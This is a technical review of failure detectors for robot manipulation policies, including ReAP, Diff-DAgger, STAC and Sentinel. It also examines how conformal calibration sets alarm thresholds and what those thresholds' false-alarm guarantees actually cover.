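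Unlike the earlier dynamics model, the world model takes only past images as input, not actions, so it predicts what usually follows such images. If the policy proposes a bad action in an ordinary scene, the forecast can't reflect that action until its first effects are visible.

Each task has its own small failure classifier, which again learns from the moments before human takeovers. The system averages this classifier's scores over several sampled futures. It also measures how far those futures are from familiar images, using the score that later papers test as PCA-kmeans. The system allows more novelty on a task as people intervene less on it.

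The policy started from 50 demonstrations per task and collected 100 rollouts per task in each of three rounds, across 12 simulated household tasks and 10 tasks on a real arm. Over the rounds, its success rate without help rose by 13% in simulation and 45% on the real arm, and its success rate with help stayed above 95% in both. As before, a person had to watch every rollout in the first round.

Combining the two warning scores again worked better than using either alone. In a simulated task where the robot sets up a mug at a coffee machine, the novelty check agreed with a supervisor's judgment 85.1% of the time, the failure classifier 87.0%, and the combination 99.4%. The study had five operators, too few to show much about how supervisors differ.

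### Scoring a planned action before the robot carries it out

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, separate the recognition of visible failure from the prediction of failure. They first train a detector that sees only the current camera images and outputs a risk between 0 and 1. Its training data are successful and failed rollouts, labelled only by outcome. Every frame of a success has the target 0. In a failed rollout of T frames, the target rises steadily:

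y_t = t / (T − 1)

No one has to label when the failure began, but the target only roughly approximates risk. If a robot drops a cup at frame 100 of a 500-frame rollout, the target at that moment is just 0.2.

The team then freezes the detector and trains a predictor. The predictor takes the detector's internal features for the current images and the first actions of the chunk that the policy proposes. It predicts the features the detector will compute after the robot has carried out those actions, typically ten steps later. The detector's last layer converts the predicted features into a risk. The system raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk exceeds its threshold.

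The comparison covers four policies on simulated tasks. OpenVLA and π0, two VLAs, performed the ten tasks of the LIBERO-10 benchmark. Fast-WAM and π0.5, a later version of π0, each performed eight two-armed tasks from the RoboTwin benchmark. The baselines include STAC, the action-consistency check from *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, and Diff-DAgger, which uses a policy's training loss. ACCEL estimates uncertainty from the path that a flow policy takes from noise to an action. SAFE, unrelated to SAFE-CHEM, is a failure probe on a VLA's internal features.

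The paper does not list false-alarm rates, but they can be calculated from its other figures. It counts a missed failure as a detection time of 1, so by the definition of timestep-wise accuracy, the false-alarm rate is 2 − D − 2A, where D is the detection time and A is the timestep-wise accuracy. All figures are averages over five thresholds, set to target false-alarm rates between 5% and 25%. The SAFE rows show the simpler of SAFE's two versions.

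| Policy and tasks | Method | Balanced accuracy | False-alarm rate | Detection time | Timestep-wise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO-10 | STAC | 0.578 | 0.78 | 0.235 | 0.490 |
| | Diff-DAgger | 0.531 | 0.93 | 0.163 | 0.454 |
| | ACCEL | 0.777 | 0.22 | 0.524 | 0.628 |
| | SAFE | 0.869 | 0.11 | 0.378 | 0.758 |
| | ReAP | 0.865 | 0.05 | 0.395 | 0.780 |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | STAC | 0.554 | 0.64 | 0.349 | 0.507 |
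| | Diff-DAgger | 0.560 | 0.66 | 0.312 | 0.513 |
| | ACCEL | 0.644 | 0.30 | 0.675 | 0.512 |
| | SAFE | 0.668 | 0.22 | 0.605 | 0.589 |
| | ReAP | 0.785 | 0.29 | 0.306 | 0.701 |

STAC and Diff-DAgger raised alarms early because they flagged most rollouts, including most successes. Their false-alarm rates were far above what the thresholds should allow, so the thresholds, rather than the signals, may explain some of their poor performance.

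ReAP had the best timestep-wise accuracy in all four settings, but not always the fewest false alarms. With π0, it was more accurate than SAFE because it flagged fewer successes, although SAFE caught more failures (84% against 78%). With OpenVLA, ReAP caught 81% of the failures and SAFE 49%, but ReAP flagged 27% of the successes and SAFE about 12%. ReAP's two alarms contribute to its false alarm rate, since a success counts as a false alarm if either one goes off.

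SAFE's result also depends on its training targets. The team replaced its original labels, which mark every frame of a failed rollout as a failure, with their own rising targets. For OpenVLA, this raised SAFE's timestep-wise accuracy from 0.498 to 0.622 but lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.797 to 0.687. With the original labels, SAFE judged rollouts more accurately than ReAP, whose balanced accuracy was 0.770, but its alarms came close to the end of the rollout.

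Liu, Qing and colleagues used a vision-language model to estimate when each failed LIBERO-10 rollout began to go wrong. For the failures that ReAP caught, its alarm came before this point by an average of 8% of the rollout's length with OpenVLA (about 43 of 535 frames) and 4.5% with π0 (about 24 frames). SAFE's alarms came after this point, by 5% with OpenVLA and 2% with π0. The estimated starting points are approximate, and an alarm that goes off early by chance also counts as an early warning.

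The evidence that looking ahead improves the warnings is mixed. The predictor does use the proposed actions, since its timestep-wise accuracy for OpenVLA fell from 0.683 to 0.618 when it was given actions from a different rollout of the same task. But in all four settings the predictor alone scored only 0.005 to 0.014 higher than the detector, which sees no actions. For π0, the predictor scored 0.745 when predicting one step ahead, 0.755 at ten steps and 0.736 at thirty. Much of the signal therefore seems to be already visible in the current image. At one threshold, the predictor caught 17 OpenVLA failures that the detector missed, and the detector caught 4 that the predictor missed. With π0 the counts were 4 and 9.

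On a real two-armed robot, the team trained a separate monitor for each of three tasks and tested it on 40 rollouts per task. ReAP's timestep-wise accuracy was higher than SAFE's for stacking plates (0.818 against 0.801) and picking up cubes (0.718 against 0.572), but lower for folding cloth (0.603 against 0.624). Only the difference on the cubes is large for so few rollouts. ReAP's detector takes about 10 milliseconds per check, and its predictor adds 14 milliseconds to the policy's 67. STAC takes 224 milliseconds and Diff-DAgger 776, including the policy's computation.

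ReAP also depends on new failures resembling those in its training data. When trained on seven LIBERO-10 tasks and tested on the other three, it reached a timestep-wise accuracy of 0.568, not far above the 0.50 of a useless detector, while SAFE's two versions reached 0.537 and 0.556. New tasks therefore probably require new failed rollouts. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) collects such failures in a simulated copy of the scene, built from 100 photographs, and uses them to learn a risk function that estimates the lowest safety score in the rest of the attempt. Its warnings came 0.41 seconds before failure on average, but the simulation had predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed on the real robot.

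## 2024: judging a diffusion policy by its own action samples

A single diffusion policy can produce hundreds of different action chunks for the same observation, so researchers no longer had to train five policies to get a spread of actions. But a wide spread can be harmless, as when a robot can go around a T-shaped block on either side.

The samples can also show fewer plans than the demonstrations contain. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) attributes this loss to training, where the paths from noise to different groups of actions mix and cross, so the network learns their average. Using a matching algorithm to pair noise samples with demonstrated chunks during training preserved more of the plans on all seven test tasks. A narrow spread of samples therefore doesn't prove that only one action is correct.

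### Measuring the spread

The simplest score is the variance of the sampled chunks. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues tested it as a baseline. At each policy call they drew 32 or 256 chunks, depending on the task, and added their variance to a running sum. They raised an alarm when the sum exceeded the 95th percentile of sums from successful rollouts.

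In the simulated task Close Box, two mobile robots have 24 seconds to fold in the three lids of a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of ordinary rollouts and 41% of rollouts with box sizes outside the demonstrated range. Across both sets, output variance caught 26% of the failures and flagged 4% of the successes. In Cover Object, where two robots lay a blanket over a box, output variance caught none of the failures and flagged 23% of the successes. The policy's action samples mostly agreed with one another about as well in failures as in successes.

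Variance also did poorly on PushT, the block-pushing task, for a different reason. That task has several good solutions, so successful rollouts had widely scattered samples too.

### The training loss as a novelty score

Lee and colleagues, whose ensemble baseline had performed so badly on block pushing, took their warning from the loss that the diffusion policy minimises in training. Their method, Diff-DAgger, computes the score after each policy call:

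1. The policy generates a chunk a for the current observation o.
2. The computer makes 512 copies of the chunk and adds random noise of varying strength to each.
3. The network processes each noisy copy as it would in training.
4. The average squared error of its predictions is the score.

As a formula, with ε for the noise and k for its strength level:

L(o, a) = mean over ε and k of ‖ f(ε, a, k) − f_θ(o, √α_k · a + √(1 − α_k) · ε, k) ‖²

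Here f_θ is the network, f is the target it learned to predict (in this case a mix of the noise and the clean chunk), and α_k sets how much of the clean chunk remains at level k.

Training reduced this error for the observations and chunks in the demonstrations. If some demonstrators turned the block clockwise and others counter-clockwise, the error should be low for either plan, however far apart the two are. The error tends to be higher for observations unlike the demonstrations, because training did nothing to reduce it for them.

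Lee and colleagues set the threshold at a high quantile of the loss over all training examples, usually the 99th percentile. The robot asks the expert for help when the loss exceeds this threshold in K consecutive checks, where K is 1 or 2.

For the main test, they trained each policy on just enough demonstrations to succeed about half the time and recorded 100 simulated rollouts per task. The balanced accuracies below are calculated from the published rates.

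| Task | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy, ensemble variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Pushing a T-block, one expert | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Pushing a T-block, two experts | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Plugging in a charger | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The loss did better than the ensemble on every task, but the size of its advantage on the charger task is uncertain. The paper gives the ensemble's accuracy there as 0.37, but if the ensemble flagged 22% of the failures and passed 27% of the successes, its accuracy has to lie between those two rates. The headline gain of 39.0% in F1 score doesn't follow from the published rows either.

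With two experts, the method flagged nearly half of the successful rollouts. The threshold for that task was the 90th percentile, so about one training example in ten exceeds it, and a rollout with many checks can easily produce two such values in a row. The loss may therefore handle several good plans better than this result suggests, but the test can't separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of having several good plans.

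All these rollouts began from ordinary random starting positions, and the policies failed mainly because they were trained on few demonstrations. The results show that the loss can identify an undertrained policy's failures, but not how it changes in an unfamiliar scene that the policy can handle.

Close Box does test this, because Agia, Sinha and colleagues included nearly the same score among their baselines. That score caught every failure and flagged only 6% of the successes with unfamiliar box sizes. Diff-DAgger did much worse in the later ReAP comparison, where it flagged most successes.

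Lee and colleagues give no average detection times. In one illustrated rollout of the charger task, the charger began to slip in the gripper at 9.1 seconds and the robot promptly asked for help. In another rollout, a robot using ThriftyDAgger asked only after it had dropped the charger, at 14.7 seconds.

They also measured whether the alarms led to useful training data. With the same number of expert demonstrations, the policy trained through Diff-DAgger plugged in the charger in 84% of rollouts, compared with 49% for behavior cloning and 37% for the ensemble. On a real arm, it stacked cubes in 16 of 20 attempts, compared with 12 for behavior cloning, and loaded bread into a toaster in 19, compared with 16. Lee and colleagues consider a needless call for help a minor problem in this setting, since the robot still receives a demonstration. Someone supervising a finished system doesn't benefit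 from that demonstration, so a false alarm only interrupts them.

### Comparing each plan with the one before it

Agia, Sinha and colleagues based their own score on how a policy's plans change over time. They call it STAC, for statistical measures of temporal action consistency. It compares successive chunks where they overlap. On PushT, with chunks of 16 steps and 8 of them executed, the first two calls overlap at steps 9 to 16:

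| | Steps 1–8 | Steps 9–16 | Steps 17–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call | executed | predicted, then discarded | |
| Second call | | predicted again and executed | predicted, then discarded |

The first call predicts steps 9 to 16 without the camera images from after step 8. If the first eight steps have the effect the policy's training implies, the second call should produce similar actions for the same steps. If the block slips or the gripper hits something, the new observation requires different actions. Agia, Sinha and colleagues compare this behavior to an internal world model that is accurate in familiar conditions and inaccurate in unfamiliar ones.

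Comparing one chunk from each call would be unreliable, because two random samples can go to different sides of the block even when nothing is wrong. STAC therefore draws a batch of chunks at each call, keeps only the overlapping steps, and measures the distance between the distributions of the two batches.

The main distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a similarity between two action sequences x and y, which is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

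s(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / β)

The constant β sets how quickly the similarity falls. With X for the first call's batch and Y for the second's, the distance is

D(X, Y) = mean s(x, x′) + mean s(y, y′) − 2 · mean s(x, y)

The first two terms are the average similarities within each batch, and the last is the average similarity between batches. Suppose two samples have a similarity of 1 if they pass the T-block on the same side and 0 if they pass on opposite sides. If both batches are half left and half right, all three averages are 0.5 and D = 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. If the first batch is all left and the second all right, D = 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. The table also lists the variance of the second batch, with left as −1 and right as +1.

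| First batch | Second batch | Variance of second batch | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 1 | 0 |
| Half left, half right | All left | 0 | 0.5 |
| All left | All right | 0 | 2 |
| All left | All left | 0 | 0 |

Variance is highest in the first row, where the policy has two good plans, and zero in the third, where it abruptly reverses its plan. MMD gives the opposite order. The second row shows a small drawback of MMD, which is that a policy also changes its distribution when it settles on one side. Successful rollouts contain such changes too, so a threshold set from them partly allows for this.

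The other distance tested is the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two probability densities. Each density is estimated as a sum of small Gaussian bumps, one on every sampled chunk. The forward version averages over the second batch and is large if the new actions were improbable under the first batch's density. The reverse version averages over the first batch and is large if earlier plans have disappeared. When a policy settles on the left, the forward divergence is only log 2, or 0.69, while the reverse can be very large. In practice the choice of distance mattered little. On Close Box, the accuracy was 0.96 with MMD, 0.92 with forward KL and 0.95 with reverse KL.

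STAC adds up the distances over the rollout:

η_t = D₁ + D₂ + … + D_j

where j is the number of comparisons made by time t. The sum allows the detector to catch persistent slight jitter that never produces one large jump, although it also grows with the length of a rollout.

A shorter execution horizon lets STAC compare batches of action samples more often, but on PushT it caught fewer failures: 95% when the robot executed 8 steps per call, 78% at 4 steps and 61% at 2. Agia, Sinha and colleagues explain that little changes in two steps, so consecutive batches are similar even in a failing rollout.

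The computation needs a batch of chunks at every call. The paper describes this overhead as negligible for its small diffusion policies, which can generate the batch in parallel, but the ReAP tests showed that it is much higher for a large VLA. *ActProbe* (2026) avoids the extra samples. Its two features are the mean squared difference between the overlapping parts of two single chunks and the overall size of the current chunk.

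### Unfamiliar boxes and a real chair

On PushT, STAC was the only method to exceed a balanced accuracy of 0.90. The changed block sizes often left the policy stuck with the T overlapping its target in the wrong orientation. Scores of how unfamiliar the scene looked also did well, because unfamiliar blocks and failures mostly coincided.

Close Box separates the two because the policy still closed 41% of the boxes with unfamiliar sizes, and a detector must not raise an alarm in those rollouts. The table shows results for five scores and a video monitor. Detection time covers only the unfamiliar sizes, and the other columns without a label cover all rollouts.

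| Method | Failures flagged | Successes flagged, ordinary boxes | Successes flagged, unfamiliar sizes | Accuracy | Detection time, unfamiliar sizes (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output variance | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 17.3 |
| Diffusion loss | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 14.5 |
| Distance to the nearest new sample | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 12.4 |
| Unfamiliarity of the policy's visual features | 0.94 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.6 |
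| STAC with MMD | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 14.7 |
| GPT-4o watching the video | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 21.0 |

The score based on visual features flagged every successful run with an unfamiliar box size, usually within two seconds. Two versions with general-purpose image networks did the same, but later. These scores depend only on the scene, not on what the policy does in it.

STAC flagged 7% of those successes and caught almost all the failures. The diffusion loss did almost as well, perhaps because Close Box has fewer alternative plans than PushT. The third row is a simpler consistency check that finds the new sample nearest to the chunk the robot was already following. It caught every failure but flagged 73% of the successes with unfamiliar sizes, so comparing full distributions did reduce false alarms. But in the ReAP comparison, STAC too flagged most successes.

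The calibration rollouts may also make STAC stricter than the table suggests. Agia, Sinha and colleagues left out successful rollouts in which the robot jittered or damaged the lids, because calibrating on them would have made the detector treat such behavior as normal. A robot that completes its task clumsily may therefore trigger an alarm. Some supervisors would welcome that alarm, but the usual scoring counts it as false.

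They then tested STAC on a real robot that pushes a chair under a table. The policy had learned from 15 videos of people doing the task, and they set the threshold using 10 successful rollouts. The test set contained 10 failures and 10 successes.

| Method | Failures flagged, of 10 | Successes flagged, of 10 | Detection time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output variance | 6 | 1 | 10.7 |
| STAC with reverse KL | 8 | 1 | 9.8 |
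| GPT-4o watching the video | 9 | 0 | 12.9 |
| STAC and GPT-4o | 10 | 1 | 9.6 |

The robot usually failed because the chair suddenly turned away as the robot pushed it, which is easy to see. Detecting 8 of 10 failures is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so STAC's two-rollout lead over output variance is weak evidence that it is the better detector.

### Policies that are confidently wrong

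In the last row of the left-and-right table, both batches agree on the left side, so both scores are zero and give no warning if left is wrong. A policy can commit to a bad plan, produce nearly the same actions at every call, and carry them out smoothly until time runs out.

Cover Object produces this kind of failure. When the box stood outside the area covered by the demonstrations, the policy released the blanket before reaching it and succeeded in only 3% of rollouts. STAC caught 12% of the failures across ordinary and changed rollouts. In a second Close Box test, with changes chosen to produce steady failures, it caught 65%. Across the two tests, it caught 44%. The published results for these tests leave out the diffusion loss, so they don't show whether it would have been high for the unfamiliar box positions. The loss could miss these failures too, since the network computes it on chunks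 that it generated itself.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues therefore paired STAC with a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that takes images and text and answers in text. The combined system, Sentinel, raises an alarm if either detector does. The model receives:

- the camera images so far, at about one per second
- a detailed description of the task
- the elapsed time and the time limit.

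The prompt instructs the model to write its own questions about how the robot and objects move, answer them, analyse the progress, and finish with "ok" or "failure". The elapsed time matters because a slow robot halfway through the task can look the same as one that is stuck. The model needs no training on the task or examples of failure.

The video is essential. When GPT-4o saw only the latest image in Close Box, it flagged every successful run as a failure, because it could not tell whether the lids had been folded in. The best model also varied by task. Even with the video, GPT-4o flagged 95% of the successful runs in Cover Object, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 65% in Close Box. The team used GPT-4o for Close Box and Claude for Cover Object, where it took a majority vote over three differently worded prompts. The team seems to have chosen the models based on the test results, so the figures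 for the combined system are probably optimistic.

| Test with steady failures | Failures flagged, STAC | Failures flagged, video monitor | Failures flagged, Sentinel | Successes flagged, Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover Object | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Close Box, second test | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.14 |

Sentinel caught 93% of the failures across both tests, compared with 44% for STAC alone, but its false-alarm rate was 7 percentage points higher. The second detector made the results worse overall where STAC already worked well. In the first Close Box test, it raised the share of failures caught from 99% to 100%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 6% to 13% and lowered accuracy from 0.96 to 0.91.

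The video monitor was also slow. GPT-4o took an average of 14.0 seconds to respond in 2024, and a Cover Object rollout lasts at most 12.8 seconds. The team ran the detectors on recorded rollouts, and the published alarm times do not include this delay. Even without it, Claude's alarms in Cover Object came at 12.0 seconds on average, and GPT-4o's in the second Close Box test came at about 22 seconds out of 24. These figures imply that the video monitor alone has a timestep-wise accuracy of about 0.49 in Cover Object and 0.48 in that Close Box test, no better than the 0.50 of a detector that never raises an alarm.

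The team accepts slower alarms for failures of this kind. A late alarm is still useful if no other sensor can detect whether the blanket covers the box, because the robot could try again. It doesn't help if the robot's steady but wrong movement makes it drop a glass.

STAC's score rises only after a new observation has changed the policy's plan, which limits how early it can warn. In a collision, that observation may arrive after the damage. The 2024 paper states that the method detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them. Agia repeats this limit in the 2026 dissertation, although its abstract describes the monitors as detecting "impending failures". With unfamiliar boxes, STAC raised its alarm an average of 14.7 seconds into a 24-second rollout. Nobody marked when each rollout began to go wrong, so the lead time, if any, is unknown.

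## How alarm thresholds are set and what their guarantees cover

Turning a score into a warning requires a threshold at which the robot should stop. Earlier methods set the threshold using an intervention budget, test rollouts or single training examples, none of which guarantees a limit on the share of successful rollouts that trigger a false alarm. Since 2024, most detectors have instead used conformal calibration, which guarantees such a limit for any score and needs no failed rollouts.

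### The rank rule

Statisticians call the basic version split conformal prediction, because it keeps the calibration data separate from the training data. For a robot it works like this:

1. Run the finished policy until it has succeeded M times, under the conditions in which the robot will work.
2. Compute the score at every check and keep the highest value from each rollout.
3. Sort the M values from lowest to highest.
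4. Choose the acceptable false-alarm rate α and take the value at rank ⌈(M + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

With M = 19 successful rollouts and α = 5%, the rank is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. If these rollouts and a new successful one all come from the same conditions, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score. The new one therefore exceeds the threshold, causing a false alarm, with probability 1 in 20. In general, a new success exceeds the score at rank k with probability at most (M + 1 − k)/(M + 1), and the threshold uses the lowest k that keeps this probability at or below α.

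The argument requires the M + 1 rollouts to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Time steps within a rollout are not exchangeable, since each camera image depends on the one before, so the rule uses a single value per rollout. For STAC, this value is the final sum of its distances, which is also the highest because the distances are never negative. The appendix of *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* uses this to prove that the bound covers every check in a rollout.

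Exchangeability is easy to break by accident. When the STAC team calibrated on the training demonstrations, which would save robot time, false alarms increased significantly, because compounding error makes even the policy's successes score higher than the demonstrations. The team left jittery successes out of the calibration set, so the bound covers only successes that are equally smooth. Retraining the policy also changes the scores, so each new version needs a new calibration.

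### A threshold that follows the task

To avoid false alarms, a constant threshold has to be at least the highest score that normal rollouts reach. Suppose that in successful rollouts a score averages 0.6 while the gripper closes on a cup and 0.1 while the arm carries it, and stays within 0.2 of these averages. A constant threshold then has to be at least 0.8. If the cup slips during the carry and the score rises to 0.5, this threshold triggers no alarm, although 0.5 is far above normal for that stage. A threshold of 0.8 during the grasp and 0.3 during the carry would catch the slip.

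Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, developed a conformal method for whole curves that makes such thresholds possible. FAIL-Detect, the detector from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, applies it to robots. It divides the successful calibration rollouts into two groups, A and B. With S_t for the score at time t, the steps are:

1. Average the scores in group A at each time t, which gives a mean curve μ_t.
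2. Choose a width profile w_t, either constant or, in a second version, larger at times when the rollouts in A differ more from one another.
3. For each rollout j in group B, compute its largest excess over the curve: D_j = max over t of (S_t − μ_t) / w_t.
4. Apply the rank rule to the values D_j to get a number h.
5. Raise the alarm when S_t > μ_t + h · w_t.

Step 3 reduces each rollout to one number, so the earlier argument about ranks still applies. The bound holds for any mean curve and width profile that don't depend on the rollouts in group B. It fails if the same rollouts supply both the curve and h, because a mean curve fits the rollouts it was computed from better than it fits a new one. It also fails if engineers set a separate 5% threshold at every time step, since each step then adds another chance of a false alarm.

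The formula for D_j in FAIL-Detect's appendix subtracts the score from the mean, so it measures how far a rollout dips below the curve. This is probably a misprint, since the alarm responds to high scores, but a detector built exactly as printed would have no bound on false alarms. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) measures deviations in both directions. This keeps the bound but makes the detector less likely to raise an alarm, because large dips also widen the band.

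FAIL-Detect also tested the band on STAC's score in eight simulated settings. The band gave earlier alarms than STAC's constant threshold in all eight. Weighted accuracy improved in five settings and fell in the other three, in one case from 0.72 to 0.46. When a robot had to put a square nut on a peg under ordinary conditions, the average alarm came at step 119 with the band and step 352 with the constant threshold. Successful rollouts of that task last 151 steps on average, so the constant threshold's average alarm came long after a normal rollout would have ended.

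These bands compare rollouts by time since the start, so if a robot reaches the cup two seconds late, its grasping scores are compared with the carrying part of the curve. The bound still holds because the calibration rollouts also vary in speed, but this variation widens the band, which lets some failures go undetected.

### Ten rollouts are too few for 5%

With M = 10 and α = 5%, the threshold should be the score of rank ⌈11 × 0.95⌉ = 11, but there are only ten scores. The only threshold that guarantees 5% is infinite, so the detector never raises an alarm. Setting the threshold at the highest of the ten scores guarantees a rate of 1/11, or 9.1%, which is the lowest that any finite threshold can guarantee.

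STAC's chair-pushing test set its alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from ten calibration rollouts. The detector flagged 9 of the 20 test rollouts, so the threshold was finite and can't have come from the rank rule in the paper's appendix, which gives an infinite threshold for ten rollouts at this level. If the percentile was the highest score, the false alarm rate is guaranteed to be at most 9.1%. If the software interpolated between the two highest scores, a common default, the bound is 2/11, or 18.2%. The single false alarm among ten successes is consistent with either bound.

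FAIL-Detect's appendix describes a plain 95% quantile, without the "+1" of the rank rule. The table applies the correct rule, with the "+1", to FAIL-Detect's real-robot calibrations and to STAC's. For FAIL-Detect, it counts only the rollouts in group B.

| Real-robot calibration | Rollouts that set the threshold | Rank needed for 5% | Lowest rate a finite threshold guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC, pushing a chair | 10 | 11 | 9.1% |
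| FAIL-Detect, wiping a spill, diffusion policy | 12 | 13 | 7.7% |
| FAIL-Detect, folding a crumpled towel | 13 | 14 | 7.1% |
| FAIL-Detect, wiping with an unfamiliar towel | 14 | 15 | 6.7% |
| FAIL-Detect, wiping a spill, flow policy | 18 | 19 | 5.3% |
| FAIL-Detect, folding a towel | 23 | 23 | 4.2% |

Only the last calibration had enough rollouts to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Even there, the plain quantile sets the threshold at the second-highest score instead of the highest, which raises the guaranteed limit to 8.3%. FAIL-Detect's simulation experiments with flow policies use at least 523 rollouts to set the threshold, so the finite-sample correction changes the guarantee by less than 0.3 percentage points.

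Changing α also has little effect when the calibration set is small. In the FAIL-Detect experiments, varying α from 1% to 10% had clear effects in simulation but muted ones on real robots. With 13 calibration rollouts, a plain quantile sets the threshold at the highest score for every α below 7.7%.

Rolland and colleagues' detector tracks the objects in the camera image and compares their paths with those in demonstrations. They set its threshold at the uncorrected quantile from a few tens of demonstrations and describe the nominal level as "approximate" and "indicative".

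### The luck of the calibration set

Even a correctly set threshold doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for a particular robot. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the bound holds on average over all possible calibration sets. If engineers happen to record 50 unusually smooth successes, the threshold will be too low and will cause too many false alarms for as long as it is in use.

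The size of this effect can be calculated exactly. If the scores are independent and have no ties, the share of future successes that stay below the threshold follows a Beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives it as Beta(M + 1 − l, l), where l is (M + 1)α rounded down. With M = 50 and α = 5%, l is 2, so the threshold is the second-highest score and the distribution is Beta(49, 2).

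The mean coverage is 49/51, so the average false-alarm rate is 3.9%, below the 5% target. But the rate lies between 0.7% and 9.1% for 90% of calibration sets, and it exceeds 5% for 28% of them. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, the usual guarantee controls only the mean, and the tail of the coverage distribution gives the frequency of calibrations that miss the target.

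| Successful rollouts | Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Rate exceeded by 1 calibration set in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | highest score | 9.1% | 25.9% |
| 19 | highest score | 5.0% | 14.6% |
| 50 | second-highest score | 3.9% | 9.1% |
| 200 | tenth-highest score | 5.0% | 7.7% |

The variance formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) implies that the spread in the false alarm rate shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration rollouts, so halving it takes about four times as many. A higher threshold reduces the risk of exceeding the target rate without more rollouts. With 50 rollouts, using the highest score instead of the second-highest lowers the chance of a false alarm rate above 5% from 28% to 8%, but the detector will then miss more failures or catch them later.

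In simulated box and blanket tasks under ordinary conditions, the main version of STAC, calibrated on 50 rollouts, flagged between 3% and 7% of successes. A threshold set at the plain 95th percentile of 50 scores should flag about 6% on average, so these results are consistent with the detector's assumptions holding.

### Failures, new scenes and combined alarms

The bound covers only false alarms. An alarm that goes off at random in 5% of rollouts satisfies a 5% bound but catches only about 5% of failures. How many failures a calibrated detector catches depends on its score and can only be measured by testing. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* uses the same kind of band for VLAs and gives a bound only for successful rollouts. Bounding missed failures as well requires recorded failures, which some failure probes from 2025 and 2026 use for this purpose.

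The bound also does not cover successful rollouts in scenes that differ from the calibration scenes. In the Close Box test, for example, the threshold on the policy's visual features worked as intended with ordinary boxes but not with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Similarly, FAIL-Detect's thresholds, set from ordinary rollouts, flagged most real-robot rollouts after the scene changed.

Engineers can recalibrate in the new scene, but that requires successful runs there, and these are rare where a warning matters most. The blanket-laying policy succeeds 3% of the time outside the demonstrated area, so collecting the 19 successes needed for a 5% threshold would take more than 600 attempts.

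When a calibration set pools several tasks, the guarantee also covers only the overall false alarm rate, not the rate on each task. If ten tasks are equally common, a detector with a 5% overall rate could flag half of the successes on one task and none on the other nine. That detector would be useless to someone who supervises only the first task.

Combining detectors weakens the bound further. When either of two detectors can raise the alarm, as in Sentinel, their false-alarm rates add up in the worst case. The Sentinel paper gives no bound for the combination because the video monitor has no calibrated threshold. Limiting each of two calibrated detectors to a 2.5% false-alarm rate keeps the combined rate within 5%, but each detector then needs at least 39 successful rollouts for calibration instead of 19.

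False-alarm rates can be measured per time step or per rollout, so readers also have to check which one a paper reports. Rolland and colleagues found that between 0.2% and 3% of normal time steps were flagged at α = 5%, and between 10% and 15% at α = 99%, and concluded that the nominal level did not match the results. But α limits the share of normal rollouts with at least one alarm, not the share of time steps. Their table-setting demonstrations last about 670 steps each. If the flagged steps were spread evenly, even a 0.2% rate would put an alarm in most rollouts, but if they were all in a few rollouts, the others would have none. The step rates therefore can't show whether the nominal level holds.

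The difference affects the headline results, which average over settings of α from 80% to 95%. At those settings, the threshold allows alarms in up to 80% to 95% of normal rollouts. The results measure whether the detector marks the right moments within a rollout, which it may still do, but an operator who had to respond to every alarm could be interrupted in most normal rollouts.

### Better policies get less reliable alarms

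Even with a guaranteed false-alarm rate, most alarms can be false if the policy rarely fails. Take a policy that succeeds 90% of the time and a detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% that catches 80% of failures. In 1,000 rollouts there are 100 failures and 900 successes. The detector raises 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so 64% of its alarms are correct. With f for the share of rollouts that fail, d for the detection rate and α for the false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

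f · d / (f · d + (1 − f) · α)

The table applies the same 80% and 5% to success rates measured under ordinary conditions in the FAIL-Detect experiments. The alarm counts are calculated for 1,000 rollouts.

| Task | Policy success rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling a tool frame (simulated) | 77% | 184 | 39 | 83% |
| Square nut on a peg (simulated) | 90% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
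| Folding a towel (real) | 96% | 32 | 48 | 40% |
| Moving a can (simulated) | 98% | 16 | 49 | 25% |

The same detector's alarms therefore become less reliable as the policy improves. With the can, three of every four alarms would interrupt a robot that was about to succeed.

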